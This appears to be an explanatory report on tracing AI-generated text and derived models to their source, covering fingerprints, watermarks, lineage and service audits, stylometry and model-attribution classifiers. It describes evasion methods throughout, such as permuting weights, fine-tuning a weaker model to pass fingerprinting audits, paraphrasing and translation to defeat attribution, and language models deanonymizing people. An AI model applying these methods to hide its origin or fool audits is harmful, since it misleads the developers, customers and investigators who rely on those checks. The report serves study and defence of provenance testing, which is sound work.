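# Tracing AI-generated text and derived models to their source when someone is hiding the link

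## What is being claimed, and what an evader can change

A provenance claim about a large language model is a statement that a text came from that model, or that somebody built another model from it. Developers make such claims to enforce licences and trace leaked or copied models. Teachers make them about essays, and customers make them when they doubt that an online service is running the model they pay for.

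In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed it was an internal Mistral model that an employee of a business partner had made public. The same year a team released Llama3-V without crediting the model it had built on, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. After public criticism, the team acknowledged this and withdrew its model. In both cases someone who knew the source confirmed it. Without such confirmation, an investigator has to work from the text or the model itself, which the evader (the person or company hiding the source) may have altered.

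### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that in English average about four characters or three-quarters of a word, by the estimate of the developer OpenAI. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

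$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Whoever runs the model also sets a temperature $T$, which controls how often the draw picks tokens with lower logits. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the chance of drawing it is $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. With only two candidate tokens, whose logits are 2 and 1, the first comes up 73% of the time at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$.

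So one model can give different answers to the same question, and two services running identical models can produce different text. Removing the random draw does not fully remove this variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities themselves fluctuated around an average, because they depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing at the time. An investigator usually has to compare many answers from each service, or the probabilities behind them, and check whether the two sets differ by more than this noise.

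### Making one model from another

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts well. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers.

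Someone with a copy of a model's weights can change them in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, for instance medical questions. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and quantization stores each weight less precisely, say as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, to save memory and money. All of these start from the source model's weights, and the result usually stays close to them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) bases its method on the observation that fine-tuning tends to change a model only a little.

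In distillation, the developer of a new model (the student) trains it to imitate the outputs of an existing model (the teacher). The student does not copy the teacher's weights, and it may have a different size and design. Distillation can require little data. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading model.

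Most derivation is open and harmless. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tuned descendants. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to have metadata and published descriptions more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Two very similar models may therefore share an ancestor without either being derived from the other.

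### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose M is the source model. An investigator may want to establish any of the following:

- the text claim: this text came from M;
- the service claim: this online service is running M;
- the lineage claim: these weights descend from M's weights;
- the distillation claim: somebody trained this model on M's outputs.

Some of these claims can be true of a product while others are false. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model Q, fine-tunes it on answers bought from M, and sells the result as a chatbot. The lineage claim is true only for Q, and the distillation claim is true for M. The service claim is, strictly speaking, false for both, since the chatbot runs neither model unaltered. The chatbot's replies may read like M's, so a text claim naming M would look plausible but be wrong. This resemblance can also help trace distillation. In *Who's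 Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for naming the model behind a text also picked out the known teacher of every distilled model evaluated. But someone who has only a text could mistake a student's writing for its teacher's.

A provider making the service claim may replace the advertised model for all requests or only some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls the first substitution and the second dilution, and lists misconfiguration and cost control among the causes, alongside misrepresentation. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies the auditor's main difficulty: honest providers also serve the same model in different ways, for example by choosing different settings for drawing tokens. "Running M" therefore covers a range of behaviour, and the auditor has to decide in advance what falls inside it.

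### What the investigator can see

Researchers sort access to a suspect model into three levels. White-box access gives the investigator the weights, while black-box access only allows sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access lies between them and, as *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes it, most often means that the service also returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned probabilities, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

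An investigator making a text claim often has only a document and does not know the prompt behind it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, treat this as a separate and strictly harder problem than testing a model the investigator can query, because anyone who can query a model can generate as much text from it as they like. One of their text-only tests needs several hundred thousand tokens to work well. Another needs only a few hundred, but the model's owner must first retrain several copies of the last part of the model.

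The evidence for a service claim is usually black-box, meaning the service's outputs and sometimes their probabilities. A lineage claim is easiest to examine when the suspect model's weights are public; otherwise, investigators have to query the model. A distillation claim is hard to test with any level of access, because the student's weights don't contain the teacher's and the accused normally holds the training data that would settle the question.

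The investigator's access to the source model also matters, and it is often much better than their access to the suspect. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) needs the source model's logits to choose its test questions, but only plain answers from the suspect. The tests of Kuditipudi and colleagues require the order of the source model's training examples. An owner who sells access to M also has logs of what each account asked, and such logs have figured in public accusations of distillation.

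In this material, the investigator looks for either a natural fingerprint, which is a trait nobody put there, or a mark the owner added. An added mark may be a planted fingerprint, which is a secret query and response trained into the model, or a watermark, which is a statistical signal in the text the model generates. Papers use these terms differently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a planted query and response a model watermark, while Xu and colleagues call it an invasive fingerprint.

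### What the evader can change

An evader can alter the text, the weights, or the traffic between the model and its users. Which claims become harder to support depends on what the evader changes.

| Move | What it changes | Claims it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of a text, by hand or with another model | Text claim |
| Fine-tune, merge, prune or quantize | The weights, and through them the answers | Lineage claim; also text claims about the altered model's output |
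| Transform the weights | The arrangement of the numbers, with the answers left the same | Lineage claim, when it rests on comparing weights |
| Filter queries or answers | What a tester can elicit from the service | Service claim; lineage and distillation claims that rest on queries |
| Answer some requests with another model | The mixture of answers a tester collects | Service claim |
| Distill | Everything except the learned behaviour | Lineage claim; it makes the distillation claim true |

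An evader can transform a model's weights without changing what the model computes. For example, the neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the evader can shuffle them and reorder the connections to the next layer to match. A number-by-number comparison with the original weights will then show little in common. *SELF* (2025) lists such permutations, along with linear mappings of the weights, as attacks that a weight comparison must withstand, and looks for properties of the weights that these attacks leave unchanged.

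Most of these moves have drawbacks for an evader, who needs to remove the evidence while keeping the text or model useful. A host who runs a stolen model could pass every answer through a second model to reword it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) notes that this takes another model of equal quality, and that someone who had one would hardly need the stolen model. Raising the temperature also hides a fingerprint, but it makes the answers worse.

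Evaders also differ in the result they want. Someone who has copied M wants the test to come out negative, while a provider who bills for M but serves a cheaper model wants it to come out positive, and so must imitate M. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits as a stronger one.

### Incidental and deliberate change

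The same operation can be innocent or evasive. A provider may quantize a model to save money, but *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also lists quantization as a way an attacker might try to remove a fingerprint. Liu and colleagues therefore list ordinary changes after release separately from changes chosen by an adversary, and ask for separate results on each.

Separating the two lists matters because a test can do very well on the first and fail on the second. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient questions will disturb its fingerprint only by accident. An evader who knows how the test works can train or filter against the trait it measures. Nasery and colleagues found that researchers had mostly checked fingerprints against harmless changes. Their own attacks, each fitted to one of ten published schemes, made between 65% and 100% of the fingerprint queries fail while the model stayed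 useful.

Their attacker knew the published procedure but not the random secrets behind a particular fingerprint. For *Stemma*, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume a weaker attacker, a provider that may know the general method but not the test questions, and that doesn't adapt its model or interface to evade them. That assumption is reasonable for a licence audit, but it would be a mistake to apply the resulting figures to a company that expects to be accused.

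### Measuring a test's errors

The true positive rate, which auditing papers often call "power", is the share of real cases that a test catches. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, and these papers often call false positives "false alarms". *Stemma* asks a suspect model multiple-choice questions and counts how often it repeats the source model's unusual wrong answers. Over 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 87.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the test would correctly match 878 of 1,000 related pairs and wrongly match 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs.

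Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the investigator declares a match. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. If three derived models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unrelated models score 0.5 and 0.2, the derived model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. *Stemma* reports an AUROC of 0.967. For an accusation, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is more informative, because AUROC also includes performance at thresholds too lax to support an accusation.

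A measured false positive rate also depends on which innocent models were used to measure it. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. If a test is tried only on innocent models that are very different from the source, the measured rate will be too low. This is why *Model Provenance Testing* compares the suspect's agreement with the source against its agreement with a set of unrelated control models.

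A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated null hypothesis is true. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the fact that language models remember examples from late in training better than early ones. If the owner of M shuffled the training data, the probabilities an unrelated model assigns to those examples should not depend on their order. If the owner then draws 999 other orders at random and none fits the suspect's probabilities as well as the true order, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. In their experiments on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The p-value is not the probability that the suspect is unrelated to M, which also depends on how common real derivatives are among the models tested.

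The meaning of a p-value depends on the null hypothesis. In this example, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is unrelated to M, so a tiny p-value supports the lineage claim. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitor services for changes, test the opposite hypothesis, that two sets of answers come from the same source. A tiny p-value there counts against the service claim, but the cause could be either a swapped model or a software update.

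Attribution means choosing among several candidate sources, and its accuracy depends on whether the list of candidates is complete. Closed-set attribution assumes that the true source is on the list. *kNNProxy* (2026), for example, scores a text under stand-ins for four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2) and picks the most likely one. It is right 84% of the time on average, but if the text came from a fifth model, it would still name one of the four. Open-set attribution allows the answer "none of these". Some systems do this with an explicit "unknown" class, as *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes for image generators. An accusation usually needs open-set attribution, because new models appear every month and an evader can use one that the investigator has never sampled.

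## What human authorship attribution shows about disguised writing

Historians, courts and security researchers use stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to work out who wrote an anonymous or disputed text. Most stylometric methods assume that the author wrote in their usual style. Since the 2000s, researchers have also tested these methods on writing by people who were hiding their style. Those experiments are the closest human parallel to an evader who rewrites a language model's output.

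### One word in the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians later disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used the dispute to test statistical methods. They published the full study as a book in 1964.

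Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace therefore counted small words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which writers tend to use at steady rates whatever the topic. They avoided words like "war", which either man would use more in an essay about the army.

The best single word was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about one-sixth of a time. Suppose that each man's uses of the word follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. If the expected count is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none at all is $e^{-\lambda}$. A 2,000-word essay should contain 6 uses on average if Hamilton wrote it and one-third of a use if Madison did. For an essay with no "upon", the two chances compare as follows:

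$$\frac{P(0 \mid \text{Madison})}{P(0 \mid \text{Hamilton})} = \frac{e^{-1/3}}{e^{-6}} = e^{5.67} \approx 290$$

This number, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds the historian held before counting. A historian who thought the two men equally likely should now favour Madison by 290 to 1, while one who favoured Hamilton by 1,000 to 1 should still favour him, by about 3.4 to 1.

Hamilton could have produced this result by writing "on" in the six or so places where he would have put "upon". Madison could have made the test favour Hamilton with even fewer changes. Each "upon" multiplies the odds in Hamilton's favour by 18, the ratio of the two rates, so adding two to a 2,000-word essay would bring the odds back to about even, and adding three would favour Hamilton by 20 to 1. Ordinary editing has a similar effect. Someone deleted one "upon" from essay No. 58 between its newspaper and book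 editions. When Mosteller and Wallace put it back, the odds for Madison fell by a factor of about 16, though they remained very large.

The actual study's result was harder to overturn because it combined 30 words and allowed a writer's rates to vary from one essay to the next. It favoured Madison for all twelve essays, with the weakest odds, 80 to 1, for No. 55. But the size of the odds depended heavily on the model. For one essay of known authorship, switching to the simple Poisson model raised the odds by a factor of 22,000. Mosteller and Wallace also warned that their calculation left out "outrageous events", such as Madison heavily rewriting Hamilton's drafts. They thought that odds of thousands to one might be too extreme once such events were included. Deliberate imitation would be another such event, and the word counts don't give its probability.

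### Adding features and authors

Counting more words makes it harder to defeat the test by avoiding one. The literary scholar John Burrows introduced a simple way to do this in 2002, now called Burrows's Delta. The investigator takes the $n$ most frequent words in a collection of texts, often 100 or more. For each word, the investigator converts its rate in a text into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. The distance between a disputed text $D$ and a candidate author $C$ is the average difference between their z-scores:

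$$\Delta(D, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(D) - z_i(C) \right|$$

If the disputed text has z-scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for three words, and a candidate has 0.8, −0.7 and 0.5, Delta is about 0.23. A second candidate with −1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 has a Delta of 1.0, so the first is the better match. When Delta is calculated over 150 words, a writer who shifts the frequency of one word by three standard deviations changes it by at most 0.02. To avoid a match, the writer has to change many habits at once. However, Delta is a closed-set method, so it always picks one of the listed candidates.

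Later methods added punctuation, letter frequencies, parts of speech and sentence structure. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to turn each text into a list of numbers that is more similar for texts by the same person than for texts by different people. The researchers don't choose the features in advance, so an evader has no set of known habits to avoid.

More features also give the investigator more chances to pick up accidental patterns. Mosteller and Wallace saw this in a simpler analysis when they chose words using half the essays of known authorship and tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, and the words most tied to topic lost most of their ability to tell the authors apart.

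In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested how well stylometry works with a very large number of candidates. They collected 100,000 blogs. In each test, they removed a few posts, usually three, from one blog and had a classifier rank all the blogs as possible sources. The classifier used about 1,200 features, chosen to be as independent of topic as possible. Its top guess was right 20% of the time, against a chance rate of 1 in 100,000, and the right blog was among its first 20 guesses in 35% of cases. When the classifier could decline to answer, more than 80% of its answers were right, and it still identified about 10% of the authors.

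Those posts came from the same blog as the writing samples. Narayanan's own account, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), describes a harder test with about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person. Given one blog, the classifier found its partner only about 12% of the time. A person who writes about cooking under their own name and about politics anonymously therefore gets some protection even without disguising their style. Narayanan added that changing one's style by hand appeared to be enough to defeat the method.

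### Identification with language models

Language models can identify an author from the content of a text as well as its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a language-model agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a second test, which matched accounts against a fixed set of profiles, the language-model method found 45.1% of the true matches with 99% of its answers correct, while an older method adapted to the same task found 0.1%. The Hacker News users had not hidden their identities, so people who are careful about anonymity would probably be harder to find. Paraphrasing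 would not have protected these users much, because a reworded post still contains the same details about career, city and hobbies.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models who wrote a single text, without giving them web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. 一水 (2026), reporting for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, writes that the reviews came from 3,342 reviewers and that accuracy varied widely between models. The least accurate of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was right 5.4% of the time.

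A review also reveals what its writer works on, so these figures measure more than style. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training. SFist (2026) reports that Claude Opus identified the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has published a great deal, from unpublished texts including a film review, a student progress report and a college application essay. It also did so when a friend ran the test on another computer. An author with little writing online would be much safer from this method, but not from one that compares texts directly. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used language models to find anonymous reviews by the same writer, with accuracy well above chance in pools of tens of thousands of texts.

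Evaders can use these models too, by asking a public model who wrote a draft and revising the draft until the answer is wrong.

### Writers who hide their style

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, ran the best-known experiment on deliberate disguise. They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 who had followed the instructions. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. For the obfuscation passage, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. For the imitation passage, they read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then described their day in his style. The task took about an hour. The participants were not professional writers and generally knew nothing about stylometry.

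Brennan and colleagues then tried three classifiers on groups of 5 to 40 candidates. One used nine simple measures such as sentence length, another used choices between synonyms, and the third used 557 features, including 403 function words. On ordinary writing, the nine-measure classifier was right 25% to 63% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, and the 557-feature classifier was right about 82% of the time with 40 candidates. On the obfuscated passages, accuracy fell to around chance, and only the 557-feature classifier stayed above it. The imitations also hid their authors. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The 557-feature classifier made this mistake about half as often as the other two.

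The writers mostly used shorter sentences and simpler words. The nine-measure classifier depends on these traits, while most of the 557 features measure habits that few people think about. This probably explains some of the difference. A disguise can also fail against a method that looks at other traits. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a later analysis of the 12-writer collection in which different software identified who wrote five of six deceptive documents, though six is too few to give a reliable rate.

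Brennan and colleagues also tried machine translation, translating passages from the earlier collection into German, Japanese or both and then back into English. The synonym classifier's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 75% when Google's software translated the text through both languages. The nine-measure classifier's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 44.4% after translation through Japanese. The translations were often poor; for example, a sentence from *The Road* about the things you put into your head came back beginning "You are dead".

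The experiment had no control group, so it probably overstated how well the disguises worked. Its baseline came from the writers' old essays and reports, where the same person often returns to the same subjects. The disguised passages were on new subjects, which would have lowered accuracy even if nobody had hidden anything. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated it with 65 new writers. All of them described their neighbourhood, but the researchers assigned them at random to write normally, obfuscate or imitate McCarthy. They also translated the normal essays. The 557-feature method (552 features in their version) gave these accuracies:

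| Disguise | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 48.9% | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Obfuscation | 29.4% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Imitation | 34.5% | 21.5% | too few writers |
| Translation via Japanese | 34.8% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Translation via German | 38.9% | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| Translation via German and Japanese | 39.7% | 28.9% | 23.6% |
| *Random guessing* | 20% | 10% | 5% |

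Obfuscation still worked, but its effect should be judged against 37% accuracy for ten candidates, which is far below the original study's figures for ordinary writing. Imitation worked less well than obfuscation, the reverse of the original result. Only 17 people wrote imitations, and they had a different prompt this time, so it is uncertain which method works better. Translation worked better than Brennan and colleagues had concluded, and the text mostly kept its meaning. Google had by then replaced its statistical translation system with a neural one. The software sometimes left misspellings such as "optomistic" unchanged, which could identify a writer who habitually makes them.

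An evader doesn't need to know how a test works. Untrained people beat several tests in an hour by changing whatever came to mind. Knowing how a test works mainly helps the evader make fewer changes.

### Blaming someone else

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) defines imitation as a form of obfuscation meant to get a text wrongly attributed to a particular author. *StegoStylo* (2026) gives a small example. After the researchers altered a text by Eric Hughes, a standard authorship program ranked another writer, John Gilmore, as the most likely author and Hughes as the least likely.

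A person can be wrongly blamed for a disguised text even when nobody is trying to frame them. Brennan and colleagues found that their classifiers often attributed obfuscated passages to the same few people, whose normal style resembled a disguised one. An average false positive rate can hide this, because the errors fall mostly on a few innocent candidates. Investigators who name a language model as the source face similar risks, including forged evidence that implicates the wrong model.

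### Automatic rewriting

Writing in a false style takes effort, so researchers have tried to automate it. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon, in which 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of Federalist essays from Madison to Hamilton. But Kacmarcik and Gamon altered only the word counts and did not have to produce a readable essay.

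From 2016 to 2018, the PAN text forensics competitions included a task called author masking. Entrants submitted software that rewrote a text to stop other programs from matching it to its author's known writing. The organisers checked whether the result hid the author, kept the meaning and read naturally. In 2016 they tested three masking programs against 44 authorship verification programs. On average, the best masking program caused the verifiers to miss about 47% of the matches they would otherwise have found.

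Mutant-X, which Asad Mahmood and colleagues published in 2019, disguises a text by trial and error. It makes many copies of the text and replaces some words in each with words of similar meaning. It then runs the copies through an attribution classifier and keeps those that make the true author look less likely while staying close to the original meaning. It combines these copies and repeats the process. Mutant-X cut the accuracy of attribution methods by as much as 64%. It needs only the classifier's output, but the evader must have a classifier to query, and the changes that mislead that classifier may not work against others.

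Current language models can rewrite a whole passage fluently without such a search. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) combines translation through Spanish and German, line-by-line paraphrasing, and a language model that rewrites the text in another person's voice. The model runs on the writer's own computer, which avoids the risk of using an online service. Wang and colleagues point out that a whistleblower who uses one may reveal more through the internet connection than through the prose.

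Rewriting by a language model appears to remove differences between writers even when nobody is trying to hide. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models mostly kept the content of the texts they polished or rewrote, but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. This leaves fewer differences for a stylometric test to detect. The rewritten text may instead contain the model's own stylistic patterns, which a different kind of classifier can recognise.

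### Detecting the disguise

Writing can show signs of having been disguised. In 2012 Sadia Afroz, Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt trained a classifier to separate disguised passages from ordinary ones. They reported an F-measure of 96.6%, a score that combines the share of disguised passages found with the share of flagged passages that really are disguised. The passages came from a survey in which everyone answered the same prompts when disguising their style, so the classifier may have learned to recognise responses to those prompts as well as the disguise.

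Automatic rewriting tools leave other signs. In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues tested several, including Mutant-X, and identified the rewritten texts with an average F-measure of 0.87. The replacement words often fit their context badly, so they had low probabilities under a language model. A fluent rewrite by a current model would contain far fewer such words.

Even a reliable detector of disguise doesn't identify the writer. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes work out which translation software someone used, and through which languages, but that this poses no immediate threat to the writer's anonymity. Suppose an anonymous letter from a company with 100 employees has clearly been run through translation software. Any of the 100 could have done that. Some may do it every day because English is their second language, and an investigator who treats translation as a sign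 of guilt would suspect them first.

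## Naming the model that wrote a text

Writing samples are much easier to get from a language model than from a human suspect, because anyone with access to the model can request thousands of them on any subject. A classifier trained on such samples can often identify the model behind an ordinary text, even if the developer added no watermark, though it works best when nobody has tried to hide the source.

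Adaku Uchendu and colleagues studied this task in 2020 under the name "neural authorship attribution". TuringBench, a collection of 160,000 short machine-written texts, followed in 2021. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classes the models used in TuringBench as outdated.

### Training a classifier

The investigator starts by giving every candidate model the same prompts. Otherwise, if one model's samples were all about cooking and another's about law, a classifier could score well just by recognising the subject. Ko and colleagues built their prompts from details of real documents, such as news headlines. They asked each model for 90 to 220 words and kept a prompt only if every model gave a usable answer.

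The next step is to turn each text into features. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) compared several types of feature on answers to 799 open-ended prompts. Eight models, each from a different family, wrote the answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Layout and punctuation alone identified the right model 52% of the time, statistics of grammar and vocabulary 61%, and an embedding, a list of numbers that mainly represents a text's meaning, 66%. Counts of words and short letter sequences reached 80%, and combining all the features added only about one percentage point.

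Token probabilities are another source of features. The investigator usually can't see the probabilities that the candidate models gave to a text, so they use probabilities from a small public model instead. TRACE, the method of Shetty and colleagues, uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. One version records each token's rank among GPT-2's predictions, then counts how often, for example, an unlikely token follows a likely one. The investigator can compare the resulting grid of frequencies with grids made from each candidate's known writing.

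Finally, the investigator trains the classifier on some of the samples and tests it on the rest. A good score shows only that the classifier works on similar prompts and the same model versions. Tests on new subjects, instructions and model versions are closer to a real case.

### Where the differences lie

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model by fine-tuning a language model that had been adapted to produce embeddings. The classifier correctly identified which model wrote the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

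They then removed different kinds of information from the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left:

| What was left of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal therefore comes from which words a model uses and how often. Some habits are easy to notice. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Others are much harder to notice. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four models did. Small words like these also distinguished Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

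Random sampling makes little difference to a model's style. Sun and colleagues tried to identify which of five temperatures a model had used to produce each answer, and they were right only 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This helps investigators, who seldom know what settings someone used.

### Newer models

Ko and colleagues got the strongest results on more recent models, using texts from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Their method, ATLAS, starts with one open-weight language model and trains a small add-on for each family to make the model better at predicting that family's texts. It then compares how well the five adapted versions predict each token of the disputed text.

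The obvious way to combine the tokens is to multiply their probabilities, but then one very unlikely token can decide the result. ATLAS limits the effect of each token. If $p_k(x_t)$ is the probability that the version for family $k$ gives to token $x_t$, the basic score for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\prod_{j \neq k}\min\left(1, \frac{p_k(x_t)}{p_j(x_t)}\right)$$

Suppose two model versions, A and B, come from different families and assign probabilities to a text of ten tokens. A gives nine of the tokens a probability of 0.5, and B gives them 0.4. On the tenth token, A gives 0.001 and B gives 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities favours B by about 67 to 1, entirely because of the tenth token. With the limit, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.82, which favours A. The full method averages this score with gentler variants that use roots of the ratios. In a smaller experiment,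 the limit raised accuracy on newer model versions from 78% to 83%.

The researchers trained ATLAS on one version from each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then tested it on new subjects, on later releases such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and on both together. The table's last column covers a different task, telling whether a machine or a person wrote the text.

| Test texts | Right family named | Machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
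|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and versions as in training | 99.7% | 100% |
| New subjects and a different system prompt | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Newer model versions | 84.3% | 99.9% |
| All of these changes | 74.3% | 97.3% |

Four other trained methods also exceeded 99% in the easiest test, but none got above 72% on newer versions. Extra samples of the old versions helped only a little. With 1,000 training texts per family instead of about 30,000, ATLAS still reached 80% on newer versions.

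The errors also varied widely between model families. In the hardest test, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude. Each family supplied the same number of texts, so at least 43% of the texts it attributed to Claude came from another family. An accusation that named Claude would therefore be much less reliable than an overall accuracy of 74% suggests.

### "Machine or human?" is an easier question

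Many published figures for AI-text detectors apply only to the question in the table's last column. Text from different language models shares patterns that human writing lacks, and a detector can use these without identifying the model. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses the tendency of language models to follow a surprising token immediately with a very predictable one. Its detector compares this pattern in a text with the patterns in two reference collections, one human and one machine-written, and reports which is closer.

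A detector's score isn't enough to identify the model that wrote a text, because several models may get the same score. Ko and colleagues tried to pick among the five model families using scores from two well-known detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and were right only 44% and 46% of the time, even on familiar subjects and versions. A teacher may need to know only whether a student used any model, but a developer who says that a text came from its own model needs to know which model wrote it.

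Telling whether a machine wrote a text at all is an easier question, but it can also be hard. The figures in the table come from a classifier trained on the same collection of human and machine texts. Without that training, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught only 13% and 12% of the machine texts in the hardest test, at the same false positive rate.

### Short, constrained and edited texts

Accuracy depends on how much text there is and which part of an answer it comes from. Sun and colleagues named the right chat model about half the time from the first token alone, and accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens. But the first token is often a stock opening such as "Certainly", which someone quoting or submitting the answer would probably cut. Modarres and colleagues found that removing words from the beginning and end of each answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 76%.

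They also tested 50-word extracts from answers that another model had paraphrased, with formatting and punctuation removed. Accuracy was about 22% for extracts from the beginning or middle and 27% for those from the end, compared with about 50% for a full answer. Accuracy was higher for unaltered extracts, but it still rose with length.

The type of writing task affects accuracy at least as much. When Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on a new set of prompts, it named the right model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of texts that the models had been asked to rewrite and 39% of summaries combining several sources. Rewriting and summarising leave a model less freedom to choose its words. Accuracy also varied widely between models. On rewriting, the classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, which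 is no better than guessing. Low accuracy on rewritten text is a serious limit in practice, since people often ask a model to polish something they have already written.

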